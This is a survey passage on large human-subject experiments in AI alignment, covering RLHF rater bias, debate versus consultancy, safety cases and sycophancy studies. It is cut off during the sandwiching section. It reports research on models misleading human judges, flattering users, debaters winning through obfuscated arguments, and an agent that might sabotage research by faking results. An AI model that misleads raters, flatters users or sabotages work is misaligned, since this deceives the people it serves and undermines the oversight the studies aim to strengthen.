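# Large human-subject experiments in AI alignment research

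## Why alignment researchers experiment on people

In human-subject experiments on AI alignment, researchers measure how well people judge what an AI system produces. Alignment means making an AI do what its developers and users intend, including where they cannot check its work. Several alignment methods rely on human judgement. People compare answers, or pick the winner of an argument between two AIs, and training pushes the AI toward whatever they approved. Whether such a method works depends partly on which mistakes people notice and which arguments sway them. Researchers cannot learn this by studying the AI alone, so they give participants the task and count the errors.

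### How a rater's error becomes a model's habit

The most familiar of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score an answer by predicting how much the raters would like it. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored these answers in place of the raters, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

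Reward models usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose two answers are equally correct, but one states the answer flatly and the other opens with "I'm not sure, but". If raters pick the flat one 60 times in 100, the reward model fits their choices by scoring it higher by ln(60/40), about 0.41, and nothing in the data shows that this gap is an error.

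Training then amplifies the raters' preference. In the usual formulation, the language model is trained to maximise its score minus β times a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The best solution multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With β at 0.2, the odds of the flat answer rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so a model that started out choosing the flat version half the time now chooses it 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, it chooses it 98% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how a mild preference among raters can lead a model to choose one kind of answer almost every time.

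Hiring more raters would reduce random error but would not remove a bias that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues formally that when raters work under psychological strain, a systematic shift in their preferences can remain after averaging and enter the learned reward, whether or not their errors are correlated. This result is theoretical, and the paper proposes an audit to look for the effect in real models.

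There is some evidence for the hedging example. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four public preference datasets and found that raters penalised doubt but did not favour "I'm certain". Annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. A public reward model trained on those datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Language models trained with human feedback expressed certainty more often than doubt, and models without that training did the reverse. The link to the language models is the weakest, because they came from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, which had their own raters and reward models. The study therefore found matching patterns at each stage but did not trace one error through a single system. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models more cleanly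 by attaching random confidence scores to answers, and the models still favoured answers with high scores.

Developers can miss such a habit even while they watch how users react. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this behaviour to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, the company had tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Such approval does little to distinguish a useful model from a flattering one. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went with the users.

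To catch this, researchers compare what people approve with the ground truth, the correct answers that the experimenters know and the participants do not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with 35 evaluators for reading questions and 10 for programming problems. After human feedback training, approval rose by 6 to 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed. A 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on this result. It reports major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic, and it finds no support for the original claims in a corrected version of one of the experiments. The critique does not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. Alignment researchers sometimes use the term "judge hacking" for winning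 approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. It is still unclear how much judge hacking ordinary training produces.

### Debate, consultancy and the judge

The difficulty grows with the AI's abilities. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference in London, Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave the example of an AI that runs many industrial robots. She could not say whether the robots were doing a good job overall, but a person could check whether one small action by one robot would have a particular small result. Methods that try to use this difference are called scalable oversight. They aim to supervise an AI on tasks that its human supervisors cannot judge well unaided. The judge is the person or weaker AI model that decides which answer is right. The protocol is the fixed procedure by which the judge gets help and reaches a verdict.

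Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the best-known protocol, debate, in 2018. Two AIs defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards each AI only for winning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates debate with someone who asks where to go on vacation. One AI answers Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no answer, so Bali wins. The judge did not have to know about expedited passports beforehand, only to see why the point mattered once a debater had made it, and perhaps to look it up.

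That short exchange is one path through a much larger tree of possible debates. The Alaska debater could have complained about the heat in Bali, but would have lost to the reply that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. It could also have praised Alaska's warm summers, and lost because it is January. A skilled debater chooses the argument with the best chance of winning, so its defeat is evidence that the other arguments would have failed too. A judge who reads one page might therefore get the benefit of an argument that would fill a book. Irving and Askell hope that the best strategy in this game is to give true and useful answers, since a lie gives the opponent something to expose. They state this as a hypothesis, which depends on two well-matched debaters and a judge who recognises an exposed lie.

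Without the Bali debater, a single AI argues for Alaska and brings up the passport, and the judge has to decide whether to believe it. The judge may ask questions, but nobody volunteers the fact about expedited service. Researchers call this setup consultancy and compare debate with it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the usual design, in which experimenters tell the consultant which answer to defend and make it the right one half the time, so a judge who always accepts the AI's answer will score 50%. The same paper cites a 2024 finding by Khan and colleagues that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. The result matters outside the laboratory because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person who has to accept or reject a single model's answer is in a consultancy.

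The capability gap, or how far the AI's ability exceeds its judge's, remains a problem under every protocol. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues, who compared oversight across four games. Debate had the highest success rate of the four when the gap was held fixed, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Irving and Askell's case for experiments

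Irving and Askell observe that people don't answer every question about what they want reliably and accurately. People have biases, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thought than anyone can give them in a short sitting. If people's answers were always reliable and accurate, the only uncertainties left in this approach to alignment would be about machine learning.

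Debate could help with all of these, or make them worse. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias will reach better verdicts. A judge with strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and dismiss the rebuttal, so the best way to win is to appeal to that bias. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may improve judgement above some threshold of ability and degrade it below. They call this an intuition and say it is unclear whether people are above the threshold.

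Theory can only partly settle the matter. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the existing proofs about debate treat the verifier as an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgments. When a person does the verifying, the paper's own guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. The mathematics takes both rates as given, so researchers have to measure them.

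Existing psychology identifies biases that could distort ratings, but it does not establish how large each error will be in a given protocol, or whether an opponent's rebuttal will cancel it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists several of these biases, including tendencies to favour whatever comes first or last and to endorse one's own worldview. The paper's two remedies, avoiding situations of extreme bias and correcting for bias with a model of human behaviour, both depend on knowing how large the errors are.

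Two experiments from October 2026 show why it would be risky to guess how debate affects human judgment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people name the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as needless jargon, flawed logic or sheer length. These devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only devices that swayed at least one of six AI models in a pre-test, so the figure may not apply to rhetorical devices in general. Debate seems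 both to inform people and to leave them open to manipulation, and it is hard to know which effect is larger on a given task without running the experiment.

In 2019, debate in natural language was well beyond any model, so Irving and Askell also proposed that people play the AIs' part, with two human debaters in front of a human judge. OpenAI had already tried a few such debates informally. These experiments involve no machine learning, and most AI safety researchers had no training in running them, so the paper called on social scientists to help. OpenAI announced that it was hiring them in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), which accompanied the paper.

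This reason for using human debaters mostly no longer applies. Language models wrote all 68 debates that Liu and colleagues used. Using models also avoids the difficulty Irving and Askell expected in finding experts who could lie convincingly. Researchers can now generate a set of transcripts once and show it to as many judges as they can afford. The case for human *judges* still holds because it never depended on models being weak.

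Irving and Askell also wanted judges tested against debaters playing as well as they can, and better models do not meet that condition. Liu and colleagues told their models which devices to use but did not train them to win against human judges, and a model with that training might find better tricks. Human actors and current models also cannot show what a much stronger system would do. Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would approve a protocol that later fails. They therefore trusted relative findings, that one form of debate beats another, more than absolute ones, and thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one. That still seems the right way to read these studies.

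### What counts as a large experiment

Most studies so far have been small. OpenAI showed the transcripts of its informal expert debates to a handful of judges. Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 participants for each setting of their experiments on how people read an AI's expressions of doubt. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, had 68 judges for consultancy and 51 of the same people for debate. A large experiment has at least several hundred participants and might have tens of thousands. The upper figure comes from Irving and Askell, who could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions to align a very advanced AI with human judgments. That is a bigger job than any single study.

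Liu and colleagues' study, with 369 participants, is at the bottom of that range, and its small size limits the results. The overall effect of the rhetorical devices is fairly clear, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four individual devices range from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero. The plan gave each device only 80 judges. A developer who wanted to know which device to forbid would need a bigger study.

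Employing many raters does not make their work an experiment, however. Ouyang and colleagues employed 40 contractors, whose rankings covered 33,000 prompts, to produce training data. The model was trained to match the contractors' preferences, so there was no separate answer key to check those preferences against. The researchers found that people who had contributed no training data liked the new model's answers about as often as the original raters did. That is evidence that raters agree with one another, but they could agree on a mistake. OpenAI's user test of GPT-4o came closer to an experiment because it compared versions of a model, but it recorded only whether people liked them.

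In the experiments that matter for oversight, researchers know the right answer, hide it from the judges, vary the help they get and count the correct verdicts. Because they knew who the culprit was, Liu and colleagues could pay each participant an extra $0.50 for siding against the culprit. By contrast, people who rate chatbot answers for a living usually work on prompts that have no recorded answer.

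## Which questions need participants, and which need many

An alignment question needs an experiment with human participants only if its answer depends on how people judge, and neither a proof nor an AI model in the judge's place could settle it. The experiment needs many participants only if the effect is so small, or varies so much from person to person, that a few participants could not show it.

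The second step is the easiest to get wrong. A model judge is quick and cheap, but researchers can trust it only on the kinds of tasks where someone has already compared it with people. In the 2026 study of debates about scientific discoveries, people corrected their judgments but weaker AI models did not, so a researcher who tested only those models would have concluded that debate did not help.

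### What proofs, experts and crowds can settle

Much of the theory of debate needs no participants. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem showing that a judge with modest computing power can correctly answer a very large class of problems with the help of debaters who have unlimited computing power, play perfectly and can cross-examine each other. Some of these problems have full solutions far too long for the judge to read. The theorem treats the judge as an algorithm, so facts about human psychology can't confirm or refute it.

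Much of the work on obfuscated arguments also doesn't need participants. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find in a realistic amount of time, and in older forms of debate a dishonest debater could use one to force a draw. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol called prover-estimator debate to prevent this. One AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The rewards are meant to make obfuscation lose, and whether it does under perfect play is a question for mathematical proof. The protocol also assumes stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer.

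*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, credits OpenAI's studies of people debating with finding that dishonest debaters could win through obfuscated arguments or ambiguous language. Searching for such flaws requires only a few skilled participants, because one convincing example proves that a flaw exists. Ten physicists trying hard to win a debate dishonestly will probably find more tricks than a thousand novices reading transcripts.

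However, ten physicists are too few to show how often a trick works. If judges reach the right verdict in 14 out of 20 debates, their true success rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. With 2,000 independent verdicts and the same 70% score, the range narrows to 68–72%. Comparing groups of judges, such as experts and novices, takes even more people, because each group has to be large enough to give a precise figure.

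Rules for pooling verdicts also need many judges. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote of three judges is then right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But some questions mislead most people. If only 40% of judges get such a question right, a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. These probabilities can be calculated without participants, but only an experiment can show how many questions mislead most people.

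### The AI Security Institute's questions

The Institute (AISI) lists open questions about human supervision, many inspired by Irving and Askell. Most are about a model that knows more than its raters and produces outputs whose quality someone could in principle determine. AISI asks how to combine the raters' judgments with any help from weaker AIs so that training on the result improves the model. It gives no sample sizes. The table applies the three steps to each question.

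| Question on AISI's list | What theory or models can settle | What needs people | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight ratings by confidence | The best weights, if each rater's accuracy is known | Whether confident raters are right more often | Many |
| Pool several raters | The gain if errors are independent | How often raters share an error | Many |
| Let raters discuss first | Little | Whether groups move toward the truth | Many |
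| Give raters more time | The best use of a fixed budget of hours | How much accuracy each extra minute buys | Many judgments, fewer people |
| Look for signs of trustworthiness in a model's tone or internals | Whether the sign goes with correct answers | Whether raters make good use of it | None at first, then many |
| Let raters question the model | Little | Which questions expose a wrong answer, and how often | A few skilled people, then many |
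| Give raters AI assistance | The assistant's own accuracy | Whether raters catch its mistakes | Many |
| Have two copies of the model debate | Who wins under perfect play | How often judges pick the right side | Many |
| Try out cross-examination and prover-estimator debate | Whether honesty is the best strategy | Whether people can follow the procedure, and how well it works | A few skilled people, then many |
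| Test stability under small changes | What happens if stability fails | How often a small change flips a verdict | Many |
| Audit suspicious AI actions | Which actions to send for review | How many rare failures auditors catch | Many judgments by skilled people |

When independent judges choose between two answers, theory gives the best weight for each judge's vote as ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first should outvote five judges like the second. But nobody knows p for a new rater on a new task. Weighting votes by the rater's stated confidence is a substitute, and it helps only if confidence rises and falls with accuracy.

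Studying the effect of discussion takes many participants because people who talk before rating influence one another. A group of five counts statistically as one observation, so comparing 100 groups that talk with 100 that don't takes 1,000 people. Studying the effect of time to reflect takes fewer, because one person can judge dozens of items under different time limits and serve as their own comparison. AISI notes that very easy and very hard choices should both be quick, and asks whether this holds for people rating AI outputs.

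The largest test so far has been of AI assistance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The pooled answer for each item was the most common one among three raters. In one form of assistance, a model offered three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, a model split the task into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high.

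Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the divided task. But on the items that the model got wrong by itself, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided task. Assisted raters did better on items the model got right, but they became less useful as a check on the model, which matters more for oversight than average accuracy does. A small study that reported only overall accuracy would have missed this. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons are observational and do not isolate the effect of assistance.

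They also tried to use confidence to choose between the human's answer and the model's. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy to about 78%. In practice, the best rule for each of 260 set-ups was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better source alone. Choosing between a human and a model is different from weighting one rater against another, but the result suggests that stated confidence may be a poor guide to who is right.

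Stability is hard to test on a few people because someone who has read a debate cannot judge a slightly altered version without being influenced by the first, so each version needs its own judges. Detecting a drop in correct verdicts from 60% to 50% after a change of wording takes nearly 400 judges per version, and a protocol's designers would want to try many small changes.

Auditing is also difficult because failures are rare. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, an auditor who reviews 200 actions will see about two. AISI worries that people's attention will drift when nearly everything they see is fine. Making failures common in the experiment would save money but remove the boredom that the researchers want to study.

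### The number a safety case needs

One way to find out how accurate judges have to be is to start from the safety claim a developer would like to make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a datacentre with no outside connection. They want to rule out that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

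In the sketch, debate training makes the agent honest enough to err in at most a small fraction of cases, ε, and further training during deployment keeps the error rate low. The sketch then assumes the worst case, in which every remaining error is a deliberate step in a coordinated plan. Sabotage takes some minimum number of bad actions, Z, so the developer must show that the agent will not get Z bad actions past the judges in a single run.

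Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and that sabotage requires 50 bad actions. If ε is 1%, the developer should expect 100 bad actions, and the argument fails. If ε is 0.1%, the developer should expect 10, which leaves some margin.

The safety case depends on human data because the training signal comes from human judges' verdicts. It needs an upper limit on the judges' *systematic* error, since random mistakes should average out over training. Average accuracy does not provide that limit. If judges score 90% in a trial, it may be that one judge in ten gets each question wrong, which pooling verdicts or long training would fix. But all the judges may instead be wrong about the same tenth of the questions, in which case training would teach the AI to answer those questions incorrectly. Researchers need several judges on each question to distinguish these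 cases.

Trials meant to show that few questions systematically mislead judges need many questions. If a trial of 300 randomly chosen questions finds none that do, researchers can be 95% confident that misleading questions make up no more than about 1% of the pool. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions with no failures, which means collecting 60,000 verdicts if 20 judges answer each question.

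Buhl and colleagues do not set a limit on human error, and they list the question of how low is "low enough" among the challenges. The question has no general answer, because the judges' error rate is a different quantity from ε. The judges' verdicts feed into the result of the whole tree of possible debates. A few bad verdicts change little if that result is stable, but even a tiny error rate could be too high if it is unstable. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on stability, which researchers have not yet measured.

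Researchers can check judges' verdicts against the truth in mathematics, but judges who do well there may do worse on questions about which research direction is promising. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a model trained to imitate human judges gives most of the verdicts, so the developer needs a second limit, on how far the model's verdicts depart from the human judges' verdicts. Buhl and colleagues say the overall argument is not strong with current techniques, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts.

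### Do people prefer flattery, and does it harm them?

Sycophancy, the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, is a good example for all three steps. *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma et al., 2023) studied it, and researchers have since traced it at least partly to preference data that reward agreeable answers, according to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026). That explanation raises several questions, which do not all need the same kind of study.

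Researchers can measure how much models flatter without recruiting anyone, because the question is about models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The comparison relied on human judgment, but Reddit users had already supplied it.

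Testing whether people can recognise a sycophantic chatbot requires participants, but not many. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots built to be very sycophantic as far more sycophantic than chatbots built to be less so. The effect size, d, was 2.32, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. As a rule of thumb, a study needs 16/d² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, so a handful would be enough for an effect this large.

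The evidence on whether people *prefer* flattery is mixed. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI, and another 804 read AI answers to a hypothetical one. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic AI more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say its advice was the most objective.

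The results differ when the alternative is an ordinary assistant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants found a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than a standard one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an "objective" AI lower on respect and satisfaction than any other version, but rated the ordinary one about as highly as the sycophantic ones. Probably people dislike an AI that withholds all validation, and today's assistants already provide about as much as most people want. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something similar. If this explanation is right, training on approval would tend to keep models about as flattering as they are now, rather than make them steadily more so.

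Harm is the hardest question. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who had talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also half a point less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, but spent no less time with other people. In the same team's separate experiment with 1,099 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other side of a conflict more. This is in some tension with the result from Cheng and colleagues, although the two teams measured different things.

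The drop in satisfaction corresponds to a d of 0.20, so by the same rule of thumb, detecting it takes about 400 people per group. Ibrahim and colleagues had somewhat fewer, with four groups averaging about 340 people each. A study with 30 people per group would almost certainly have missed the effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann's main experiment suggests the opposite. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then some talked to a chatbot, and then everyone decided. The standard chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people *away* from their leanings, narrowing the gap between those who leaned opposite ways by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. On tasks with a correct answer, it made people somewhat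 more accurate. An extra-sycophantic version weakened this benefit, but did not leave people significantly more polarised than those who had no chat.

The researchers had also asked 249 experts to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the chatbot to polarise people. Their theory was plausible, but they were wrong about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to be careful at the second step of the test. The theory may still hold elsewhere. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule, and Conlon and Schwardmann cite it as evidence that AI use may heighten confirmation bias.

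Much of the disagreement comes from the studies making different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a franker one and found that flattery did harm. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that extra flattery made advice worse, but their participants still did better with a flattering adviser than with none. The first comparison matters more to someone training a model, who is choosing between two ways of building the assistant. The evidence that a flattering AI does harm compared with a franker one is fairly good for personal conflicts and weaker for everything else.

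### Is alignment a human problem?

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for this kind of research in *AI alignment is a human problem*. People are delegating consequential tasks to AI agents that work fast, at great scale and in ways that are hard to inspect. These agents can solve expert-level problems and still fail unexpectedly. Social norms and institutions keep the risk tolerable when people delegate to other people, but AI agents are not bound by them.

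Voudouris and colleagues argue that training and oversight depend on human judgment at every stage, when people select training data, state preferences, audit a finished system or watch it work, yet researchers have paid little attention to how people make these judgments. They conclude that alignment is largely a human problem, and that the central task is to strengthen human supervision so that it stays reliable as AIs produce more work and exceed what unaided people can check. They name five bottlenecks: biased judgment that shifts with context, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and checks that require expertise the supervisor lacks.

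*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal from an overlapping group, asks what human feedback measures. Psychologists have known for decades that adding an irrelevant option can change which of two others people prefer, and that mentioning a number beforehand can pull people's estimates toward it. Researchers have rarely tested how far such effects distort ratings of long, open-ended AI answers. By the three-step test, this question needs large samples because the distortions may be modest and vary from person to person.

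The weak point in the argument is the word "largely". Buhl and colleagues describe two parts of the alignment problem: giving the AI the right training signal, and making sure it still pursues the intended goal in new situations. Better judges help with the first, but an AI trained on flawless judgments could still learn the wrong goal, and experiments on people would not reveal that. Contested values are a different problem. An experiment can measure how far people disagree about what an AI should do, but there is no answer key for checking who is right.

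The strongest objection is that developers are replacing human raters. They increasingly train models on AI feedback, in which a model compares answers according to written principles, and on rewards that a computer can check, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. Neither method needs a person to rate each answer. If human ratings disappear from training, the biases of human raters might no longer seem to matter.

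For mathematics and much of programming, this objection is largely right. A proof checker's result does not depend on how confident an answer sounds. But somebody still has to decide what the checker should reward and find out whether the reward matches what people wanted. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that reward models and written principles both move the alignment problem into the specification, which may itself fail to capture the human objective. If a model rates answers for honesty, for example, someone has to confirm that it is rating honesty rather than a confident tone.

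Many important tasks also have no automatic check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these tasks "fuzzy" because they lack clear criteria and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Alignment research includes many of them. One of the paper's examples is deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether a new AI is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Breaking such a task into smaller parts helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but experts are likely to disagree about some of the parts too.

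Some evidence also suggests that people still contribute something a second model would not. Shi and colleagues found that their human raters' mistakes overlapped less with a model's than two models' mistakes overlapped with each other. Someone who always knew which of two sources to trust would have reached at least 78.1% accuracy with a person and a model, and 74.9% with two models. The need for people may be more permanent for questions of value. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that people will have to keep confirming that AI systems act on human values, because those values keep changing.

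Validating an automatic signal takes far fewer human judgments than producing the signal by hand, so studies of how crowd workers rate chatbot answers may matter less in future. Studies of auditors, and of experts who check an AI judge's work, should matter more. A validator's mistake can do more damage than a single bad rating, because developers may then apply the approved signal to millions of answers.

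## Choosing tasks with a known answer that the judge cannot check

An experiment on oversight needs questions that the experimenters can answer and the judges can't. If judges can work out the answers by themselves, their accuracy is a poor measure of the help they got. The AI also has to know the subject well enough to argue about it, and in debate or consultancy it has to make a good case for wrong answers too.

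It is hard to meet all these conditions at once. If a question comes from a textbook, the judge can look up the answer. Obscure or difficult questions prevent that, but both the AI and the experts who write the answer key make more mistakes on them. On very easy questions the answer key is reliable, but nobody can argue convincingly for the wrong answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, notes that people by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that need scalable oversight, which makes it hard to verify that any oversight method works.

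Most researchers have settled for creating an artificial knowledge gap between the AI and the judge by letting only the AI read a text. A few have looked for questions beyond the judges' knowledge, and one team recruited judges who lacked an entire skill.

### Hiding the text

The reading experiments all use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who had read a whole story wrote the questions, and other readers checked the answers. This gives experimenters a fairly reliable answer key, and anyone who has not read the story is at a disadvantage.

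In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) partly hid the story by giving judges only 90 seconds to consult it. They hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with short extracts as evidence. Then 194 crowd workers chose between two answers to each question. Depending on the question, they saw the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. The extracts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not. On questions where the wrong answer had misled hurried readers and careful readers had rated it the best decoy, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts added, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments.

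One possible reason was that neither writer had replied to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added written rebuttals, raised the time limit to five minutes and kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot. These judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with extracts alone and 72.2% with the arguments and rebuttals as well. The difference was not statistically significant.

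In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges could not read the story at all. They saw only what the debaters wrote, including short quotes that the software marked as genuine. The researchers suspect that the earlier judges learned enough by skimming the story to ignore the arguments. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge was of almost no use to the judges. In 91% of debates, the judge started out giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

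In a long enough debate, the debaters would end up quoting the whole story, and the judge would know as much as they did. To discourage long debates, the researchers scored judges by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1, and one who reached 90% after two extra rounds scored about −0.25. Debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

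Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. This is the first clear result in favour of debate, but the comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers started the debates in February 2023 and developed the consultancy comparison only in June, and the mix of participants changed in between. Besides the hidden story, their debates also differed from earlier ones in that judges could ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they liked. Any of these changes might have contributed to the result.

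Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were then right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 consultants did so 13% of the time. Because GPT-4 rarely misled judges even in consultancies, these sessions left little room for debate to show an advantage.

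Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better arguments from a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. It wrote 16 drafts for each turn, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges, whom the researchers had trained and selected from a group of 30, gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate experiment with no arguments, judges were right 60% of the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy. This surprised the researchers and suggests that judge interaction does not explain why debate worked here and failed in 2022.

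The supply of questions about hidden text is also limited. A judge who has read a debate about a story knows something about that story, so Khan and colleagues could use each story only once. They also kept only questions that every unhurried reader answered correctly and most hurried readers got wrong. These rules left 200 usable questions for all their experiments with people. The filter makes the answer key more reliable, but it also removes the questions on which careful readers disagree, and overseers will face many questions of that kind.

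### Sandwiching

The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a more ambitious design in 2021, called sandwiching. Experimenters choose a task on which a model's knowledge falls between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the result at the end. Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on much outdated research and nonsense from social media. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice. If they succeed, and doctors confirm it, the same method might later work on a model with more medical knowledge than the doctors.

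Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants lacked the knowledge to answer questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and a five-minute limit left them too little time to answer questions from QuALITY. They could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. Each question set had five participants and 100 questions per condition.

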